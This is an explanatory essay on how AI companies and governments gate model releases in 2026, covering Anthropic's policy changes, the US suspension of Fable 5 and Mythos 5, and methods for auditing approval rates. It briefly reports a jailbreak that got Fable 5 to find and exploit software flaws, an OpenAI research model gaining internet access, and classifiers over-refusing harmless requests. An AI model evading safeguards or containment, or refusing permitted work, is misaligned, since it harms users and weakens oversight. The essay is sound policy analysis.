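Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter ones planned for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

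Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, which weakened its case for persuading governments and other companies to act. It also said that one company might be unable to implement some future safeguards alone, and cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

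Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose each of five developers creates a 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls only to about 7.8%, and it could rise if the other four become less careful. But if all five reason this way, none will stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risks against each other's could all lower their standards.

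The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this among the company's justifications for the change. Any review in which the applicant reports its own result has this weakness. One solution is to remove the consequence. Another, which would have kept the pause, is to let someone outside the company decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

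The timing also looked convenient. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic (2026), ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than the company wanted. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the company's defence, it had already done much of the work that the old threshold would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

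### Replies to the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, disliked the new policy at first but later supported most of it. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Publishing a report that admits high risk and carrying on probably wouldn't attract the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking a public promise to pause would. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

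The old promise also had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent protections.

Critics accused Anthropic of making the promise look more binding than it was. They have a good case, because Anthropic put the promise in its description of the policy and the exception in a footnote, and did not correct people who overlooked the exception. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. The critics' case gives people a reason to doubt the promises that replaced the pause, though it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept the pause.

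Those promises are mostly about openness. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals. Williams and Freund welcomed both but objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also argued that a company that blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive did so in November 2026, proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

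### The policy in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July and was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. It requires a delay only if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model that reaches the AI research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer.

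One roadmap goal shows that a non-binding target can work. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders paid to find them through its bug bounty programme. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But the company chose both the goal and the test of success.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. It also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. Five days after the review, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected,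 not because of what current models had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document published the day before had judged that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall pace.

Anthropic admitted reaching this threshold less than nine months after it dropped the pause. This fits the argument that the old policy discouraged such admissions, although METR's review and the legal risk of misleading investors may have mattered more. The admission made outside review compulsory for any significantly redacted Risk Report on such models, but it did not oblige the company to stop.

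### Releases that companies held back

Google held back chatbots before any company had a safety framework. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but the company did not offer either to the general public, partly because of concerns about safety and bias. Google let small groups try LaMDA from 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly became popular. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March.

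Google's reviewers had some reason to worry. An early advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion. Shareholders bore that loss, but people who could have used a helpful chatbot earlier also lost out. ChatGPT's release gave the public a comparison that Google's caution had prevented, as British prescriptions did for metformin. The release doesn't prove that LaMDA was ready in 2021, but it shows that competition changed Google's standard very quickly.

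In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it judged the model much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploitation is the more worrying skill in an attacker's hands, so Epoch AI's findings give reasonable support to the restriction.

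The delay was short. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government's export controls took Fable 5 offline three days later. Anthropic's earlier restriction, its most cautious release decision of the year, was a judgement that its framework did not require. The policy had only ever listed cyberattacks as a risk under assessment, without a formal threshold, and version 3.0 had removed them.

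In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, so the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. For these reviews the company writes a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the next stage.

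A review before staff use is important because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers see it. But the pause is weak evidence on whether OpenAI's release review is too strict, because the pause followed an accident, lasted eleven days and involved no product rejection.

### Too strict, or too easy to change?

None of these reviews amounts to a de facto ban. The frameworks have mostly changed how companies release models, not whether they release them. Among the cases above, the longest delay since the frameworks began was about two months, between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

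There is more evidence that companies loosened limits as those limits became inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind removed the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress from its AI research threshold, and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, whereas Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 of its safety policy.

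Each change could have an innocent explanation, since companies wrote the first rules with little experience. Anthropic also tightened some rules, for example by adding a threshold for weapons programmes in March 2025. It appears here so often partly because it publishes a log of its changes, so a more secretive company would look better by this measure. Still, if companies were only correcting mistakes, they would sometimes make a limit stricter just before it applied, but in these examples they loosened the limits that were about to apply.

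The record shows that a company's threshold is weak protection if the company can change it once the drawbacks of keeping it become clear. It provides much less evidence about how many approvals were mistaken. METR, which had seen private evidence, judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, and a loosened limit may be closer to the right one than the original.

Much of the evidence needed to tell whether a company's release review has become a de facto ban is private. Companies publish test results mainly for models they release, and they do not normally list the models or features that their reviewers refused or delayed. An outsider who counted only published reviews would find that nearly every model passed. Companies also rarely report how often their classifiers block harmless requests, so a biologist's legitimate question may be wrongly blocked without anyone counting it.

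Outside reviewers don't fully solve the problem. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They propose audits with secure access to private records, and rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

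## Government review of AI models

Companies can loosen their own release rules, so a government that distrusts their judgement has to step in. The US government did so twice in June 2026. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third model. The restrictions lasted between 13 and 18 days.

### Testing without a veto

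The government had been testing AI models for some time without any power to block them. A 2023 executive order under President Biden set up the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, often supplying versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff can see what the models themselves can do.

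On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement includes no results and no information on whether any company changed its plans because of a test. The evaluations don't count as approvals, because CAISI had no power to refuse approval.

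CAISI is also open to political pressure. Its previous director, a former Anthropic employee, was forced out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Outsiders will find it harder to trust CAISI's test results if its director can be removed that quickly.

President Trump's order of 2 June gave a large part of the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is more secretive than CAISI. Under the Federal Register text, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". CAISI kept the unclassified evaluations. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

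### How a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order did not apply to American citizens, but Anthropic shut down both models for all customers that evening.

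Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. If 2% of a service's 10 million customers in the United States were foreign nationals, 200,000 people would still have had access that the order prohibited.

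Anthropic was in effect running its own review of each customer. Turning away an American loses the company a little money, while serving a foreigner could mean heavy fines or prosecution. If the second error is 10,000 times as bad as the first, the company should, under the cost rule, serve only customers it is more than 99.99% sure are American. A billing address can't provide that certainty, so the company couldn't reliably tell permitted users from forbidden ones and refused everyone.

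Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reached the same conclusion in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban" and pointed out that some of the employees who created and maintained the models were foreign nationals. A similar order might do less damage in future if developers could establish users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that can do this.

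### Whether the withdrawal was a mistake

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

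Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, because blocking a product prevents only the harm it adds to what people can already do with other tools. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

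A senior administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Froman lists two other explanations then in circulation. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The other was its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Outsiders who don't know the real reason can't work out the government's threshold, or even whether that threshold concerned the model's risk.

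Anthropic also warned that if the government withdrew every model with even one narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. If each hour of testing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a narrow jailbreak, 3,000 hours will find at least one about 95% of the time. Such a rule would stop nearly every model, and the most heavily tested models would be the most likely to fail. However, the government did not apply this rule to the whole industry, and it let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic still thought no model could be made immune to jailbreaks.

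Briefly suspending a model can be right even if the alarm later proves false. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that the jailbreak exposed the model's full hacking ability, which would do 1,000 units of harm, and that 18 days without the model would do 30 units. Suspending it is the better choice because it avoids 50 units of expected harm. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is only 20 units and the model should stay available. Officials may well have been unsure enough on 12 June to justify a suspension. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify, since comparing Fable 5 with weaker models should not take that long. Nationality was also a poor test of who might misuse the model. Froman blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with tools such as export controls.

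The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so programmers face more false rejections.

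### GPT-5.6

On 25 June two White House offices were reported to have asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), officials approved access customer by customer. The limited preview began on 26 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

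OpenAI's own policy had not required this. The company said the model had not crossed the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Quartz reported that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5, which officials had just restricted, so treating the two alike was at least consistent.

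CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The review may therefore have made the model safer, but Altman had good reason to be polite, since OpenAI will want the government's goodwill for its next release.

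### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review process. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, and its staff went through the framework with companies the next day. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) shows that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

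Outsiders know about the framework mainly from the order and from people who attended the meetings. It covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose a national security risk and are *closed-source*, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's service. It doesn't clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It excludes *open models*, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, which can last up to 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use of it.

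The order's 30-day limit applies to the period before a model's release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, although people often describe it as the wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days without anyone exceeding the limit.

Even a 30-day review is long for an AI model. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days and the government holds each one for 30, customers can't use the company's best model a quarter of the time. A ten-month drug review takes longer, but a drug usually stays useful for decades.

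The administration then relied more on the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and it set the end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could add a second check or return most of the checking to the companies, depending on how independent the outside auditors are.

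### The known decisions

| Model | What the government did | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic withdrew it for everyone | 12 June | Controls lifted 30 June | 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | 12 June | Some US organisations regained access 26 June; controls lifted 30 June | 14 to 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit access to approved partners | 26 June | Public launch 9 July | 13 days |

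More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 early, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The table shows that the government can take a leading model off the market within hours, and that it let all three models through in under three weeks. It gives little evidence of how often the government would refuse a model. Even if the decisions were independent, three approvals out of three would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a review process that permanently refuses up to 63% of models. The decisions were not independent, because two of them concerned the same underlying model.

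CAISI's 40 evaluations were tests without a veto. Had they been 40 approvals with no refusals, they would have narrowed that range a great deal, putting its upper limit at about 7%. Reviews under the August framework could produce real decisions, but a company that quietly waits 30 days or drops a model after a private warning leaves no public trace. The WTO panel was able to reconstruct Europe's moratorium from the dated history of each application, but outsiders have no such histories for AI models.

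Companies have continued to release frontier models since the framework began, so the government has not stopped releases altogether. However, the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in effect a brief ban on those two products.

### A licence in all but name, or too weak a check

The White House denies that it licenses models. An official disputed a report that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, according to Axios' July *Scoop* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) agreed that the June order is voluntary in form but pointed to the process behind it, including the classified tests and a review window that the government manages.

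The best test of a voluntary scheme is what happens to a company that declines. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before the export controls, Anthropic refused a voluntary measure and then became subject to a compulsory one. That would support the Center for American Progress, which calls the arrangement de facto licensing and says that experts across the political spectrum also call it that.

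The Center worries more about favouritism than strictness. It imagines a president who delays one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested, or who gives early access to one political party and not the other. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to reverse the decision. Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent and based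 on technical facts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The scheme already excludes open models. Fortune (2026) observed that this seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model called GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment after the release, when anyone could already download the model.

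An American review could not have stopped that release. Such a review can delay a dangerous ability only while the reviewed companies are ahead. Excluding open models from review may not help their American developers, since some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

Both sides' complaints can be true. The government may have been too strict with Fable 5, since the reported jailbreak seems to have revealed only what attackers could get from weaker models. The government's framework also ignores models that could do similar damage and that nobody can withdraw.

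### Would drug-style approval work?

Several proposals would replace this improvisation with a legal approval process like the one for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined such approval regulation, in which the government requires certain tests and grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the harms are uncertain and possibly contagious. The events of June illustrate two other reasons they give.

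One difficulty is that nobody has settled what the product is. A drug is a fixed molecule at a stated dose, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, and the version of Fable 5 that returned on 1 July had a classifier that the June version lacked. A regulator could approve the model, the model with its safeguards, or each particular use. If it approved only the model, its approval would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If it required approval for every combination, companies might need a new licence for each adjustment, including security fixes.

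Reviewing AI models differs from reviewing drugs because many parties share responsibility for the final product. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product. The original developer of an open model can't control the later steps at all. The FDA deals mostly with a single company that runs the trials and makes the drug.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of these problems with approval by learning from lighter kinds of AI regulation and by improving the tests. Congress expanded the FDA's powers in stages, requiring proof of safety 24 years before the 1962 law. Hacking ability may be the most promising place to begin, because testers can check whether a model produces a working attack. The June dispute shows how much a shared test would help. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability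 they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily attackers can use them and how easily others can find them. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on added ability.

A regulator could also copy the FDA's drug review procedures before copying its tests, starting with the letters that explain each refusal. Anthropic, by contrast, says the letter it received lacked specific details and that it had to learn the rest from conversations.

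### Amodei's plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

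The wait is unusual because it applies to a model's use inside the company. If a company takes six months to build each generation and relies on the previous one from the start, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens each cycle by a third to a half. The August framework already has a milder version, which restricts employees' access for up to 30 days.

A fixed wait has an advantage over the reviews that turned into bans because it ends on a known date. The power to block training carries more risk of becoming a ban. A blocked training run never produces a model, so nobody could later find out what it would have done, and officials would face little pressure to reconsider. But preventing the model from being created is valuable if it could be dangerous before its release. A law could reduce the risk of a lasting ban by making each block expire unless officials renew it and give their reasons.

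Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape the rules to hold back competitors. Anthropic does have a lot to gain from rules it can meet more easily than others. The charge fits the resident evaluators and compulsory assessments better than the wait, because they could be a heavy burden for a small developer. The wait would mostly hold back leading companies, including Anthropic, because only they have much stronger models to wait for.

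### China's published list

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process. It counted 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, and more than 600 by late 2025. A service built on a listed model needs only a simpler registration with local officials. Approvals are growing too fast for the process to be a de facto ban on AI services in general.

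China also publishes its test. A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail. No comparable American rule limits how many harmless requests a model may refuse. The changes that Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back caused it to refuse more of them.

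However, the standard is a poor guide to what a model should refuse. Its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", so some of the required refusals are political censorship. A model must also answer some questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't avoid these subjects by making its chatbot refuse to discuss them.

The list also leaves out unsuccessful applications, and the regulator doesn't publish how many companies applied, how long they waited or how many gave up. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that applications for AI features Apple had developed with the Chinese company Alibaba had stalled at the regulator, which the list didn't show. Calculating an approval rate requires the number of applications as well as the number of approvals, but China publishes only the approvals and the United States publishes neither.

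## What an approval-rate audit can show

If a regulator published the applications it receives as well as its approvals, anyone could calculate its approval rate. The rate alone would still reveal little, because it combines three quantities that outsiders usually don't know.

### One rate, many possible gates

Let s be the acceptable share, a the chance that an acceptable candidate gets approval, and e the chance that an unacceptable one does. Then

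approval rate = sa + (1 − s)e

The part sa is the correct approvals, and (1 − s)e is the false ones. Very different gates can produce the same total.

| Gate | Acceptable share (s) | Acceptable candidates approved (a) | Unacceptable candidates approved (e) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Refuses two thirds of the good candidates | 90% | 33% | 0% | 30% |
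| Approves over a fifth of the bad candidates | 10% | 100% | 22% | 30% |

Out of every 100 candidates, the gate in the middle row wrongly refuses 60. The gate in the last row wrongly approves 20, which is two thirds of its approvals.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They solve the equation for s, which gives s = (approval rate − e)/(a − e) in the notation used here. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this formula and explains that it fails when a equals e, because a test that is equally likely to be positive for sick and healthy people gives no information about who is sick. An auditor can therefore calculate the acceptable share only after measuring both error rates.

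An outside estimate of s, the share of candidates that are acceptable, also helps by setting a minimum number of errors. If experts think that 90% of candidates are acceptable and the gate approves 30%, then by their estimate it wrongly refuses at least 60 of every 100 candidates. But an approval rate that matches s doesn't show that the gate is accurate. If 30% of candidates are acceptable, a gate that approves half of the acceptable ones and 21% of the others also approves about 30% overall.

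### Who applies

The share of applications that are acceptable also depends on the review process, because people decide whether to apply partly by guessing whether they will be approved. Imagine 1,000 researchers who each want to run a study of some type. Of these studies, 900 are acceptable, but the board would approve only 50. If everyone applied, the approval rate would be 5%. If the researchers know the board's habits, the 50 who would be approved apply along with perhaps five others, and the rate is 91%. The board blocks 850 acceptable studies in both cases.

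Legal scholars have studied this effect since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee review the evidence in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* and find strong support for that claim. Their most striking example comes from thirteenth-century England, where judges began taking jury verdicts in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. This showed how cases that normally never reached a verdict would have ended. Juries found 37% of defendants guilty in the settled cases and 82% in the unsettled ones.

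Klerman and Lee argue that plaintiffs' win rates can reveal something about a court's standard, whereas Priest and Klein thought selection was too strong for that. Because selection is only partial, we can still learn from differences in win rates between judges, or in one court over time. The same should hold for approval rates at safety gates, and the best time to look is just after a rule or a reviewer changes, before applicants have adjusted.

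An approval rate near 100% can also mislead, because it can leave out changes and withdrawals made before the final decision. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether American intelligence agencies may spy on particular targets, rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, and critics called it a "rubber stamp" (The Washington Times, 2018). In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. But the government must first submit a draft, which it can change or withdraw if the judges object. The courts' own count covers 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, of which the judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

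The judges changed or refused 39% of the government's initial requests, so they weren't automatically approving everything as submitted. But this doesn't show that the surveillance they approved was justified, because a court that habitually trimmed bad requests and then approved them would produce the same figures.

### Runs of refusals

A long run of refusals is easier to interpret than a rate, because an auditor can calculate how likely it would be at a well-run gate. Suppose 30% of candidates are acceptable and the gate should approve 90% of those. Each candidate then has at least a 27% chance of approval, since the gate may also approve some unacceptable ones. The chance of ten refusals in a row is at most 0.73^10, or about 4%, and the chance of twenty in a row is at most about 0.2%.

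| Acceptable share | Chance of 10 refusals in a row | Chance of 20 in a row | Run needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 6 |
| 30% | 4% | 0.2% | 10 |
| 10% | 39% | 15% | 32 |
| 3% | 76% | 58% | 110 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed acceptable share, so the auditor should choose that share before looking at the decisions and explain the choice. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, so refusals of ten versions of one flawed proposal should count as closer to one refusal than to ten.

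An auditor who searches a record for long runs of refusals can also easily find them by chance. In 500 decisions, a gate with a steady 27% approval rate will produce about six runs of ten or more refusals, and has about a one in five chance of producing a run of twenty. The 4% figure applies only to ten cases that the auditor picked in advance, such as the next ten.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which hospitals use, is a better method for continuous checks. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) uses one to watch for newborns in poor condition. It takes the usual rate from four earlier years and sets the chart to detect a 50% rise or a halving in the odds. For a gate with a 27% approval rate, a chart designed to detect a halving of the approval odds would add 0.15 points for each refusal and subtract 0.55 for each approval, never going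 below zero. The auditor investigates when the total passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. Unlike a test for unbroken runs, the chart also picks up a long stretch with only an occasional approval.

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a version of the chart for surgery that adjusts for each patient's risk, and they warn that adding up results over a long period can delay the discovery of a change. However, such a chart detects only departures from the gate's own past, so the total will stay low if the gate was already refusing good candidates when the chart began.

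### Changes over time

Suppose a board approves 90% of low-risk studies and 30% of high-risk ones. One year it receives 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk studies and approves 78% overall. The next year it receives 40 low-risk and 60 high-risk studies, and its overall rate falls to 54%, although it hasn't changed its standard. To remove the effect of the changing mix, the auditor applies each year's approval rates for each type of study to the same mix. With the first year's mix, the adjusted rate is 78% in both years.

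A change in the mix of applicants can have a large effect on the approval rate. In January 2026, large companies had twice the approval rate of the smallest applicants at the US patent office, according to Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026). If many more small inventors applied, the overall rate would fall. Adjusting for applicant type would correct for that, but not for a change in the quality of applications within each type.

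The patent office's approval rate also depends heavily on how it is defined. Carley and Hegde, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, followed 2.15 million applications from 1996 to mid-2013 and found that only 55.8% became patents directly, without related follow-up applications, though many experts had believed that the office approved nearly everything. In a summary by NYU Stern, Hegde warned that too low a rate may discourage inventors from applying, or from investing in inventions at all.

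Crouch (2026) grouped patent applications by month of filing. The approval rate fell from about 71% for applications filed in 2001 to 59% for those filed in May 2006, then rose to 82% for early 2020. These figures exclude pending applications, which makes little difference for old filings but inflates the rate for recent ones. Crouch expects the latest rates to fall as the remaining cases finish. Excluding pending cases can completely hide the problem at a regulator that stalls. If it approves ten applications out of 100 and never answers the other 90, its approval rate among finished cases is 100%.

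Approval rates grouped by filing date are also slow to show changes, since an application can take years to finish. *The Real-Time View* (Crouch 2026) groups cases by the month in which they ended, which shows changes sooner, but an agency that clears a backlog of weak old cases will seem to have suddenly become stricter. *The Third Way* (Crouch 2026) uses the date of the examiner's last action, because the applicant may take months to abandon the application after the examiner has in effect decided. An auditor who wants to know whether a new director changed the standard should use the examiner's date. The filing date is better for finding out how applicants who filed in the same period fared.

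### Comparing reviewers on like cases

When reviewers in the same institution receive similar cases, differences in their approval rates are hard to blame on the applicants. The Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined the 1,062 American disability appeals judges who each finished more than 200 cases in the 2023 financial year. They approved 57% of claims on average, but individual rates ran from 6% to 95%. Agency policy is to assign cases in rotation, so judges in one office should see a similar mix, yet in one office, one judge approved 91% and another approved 21%.

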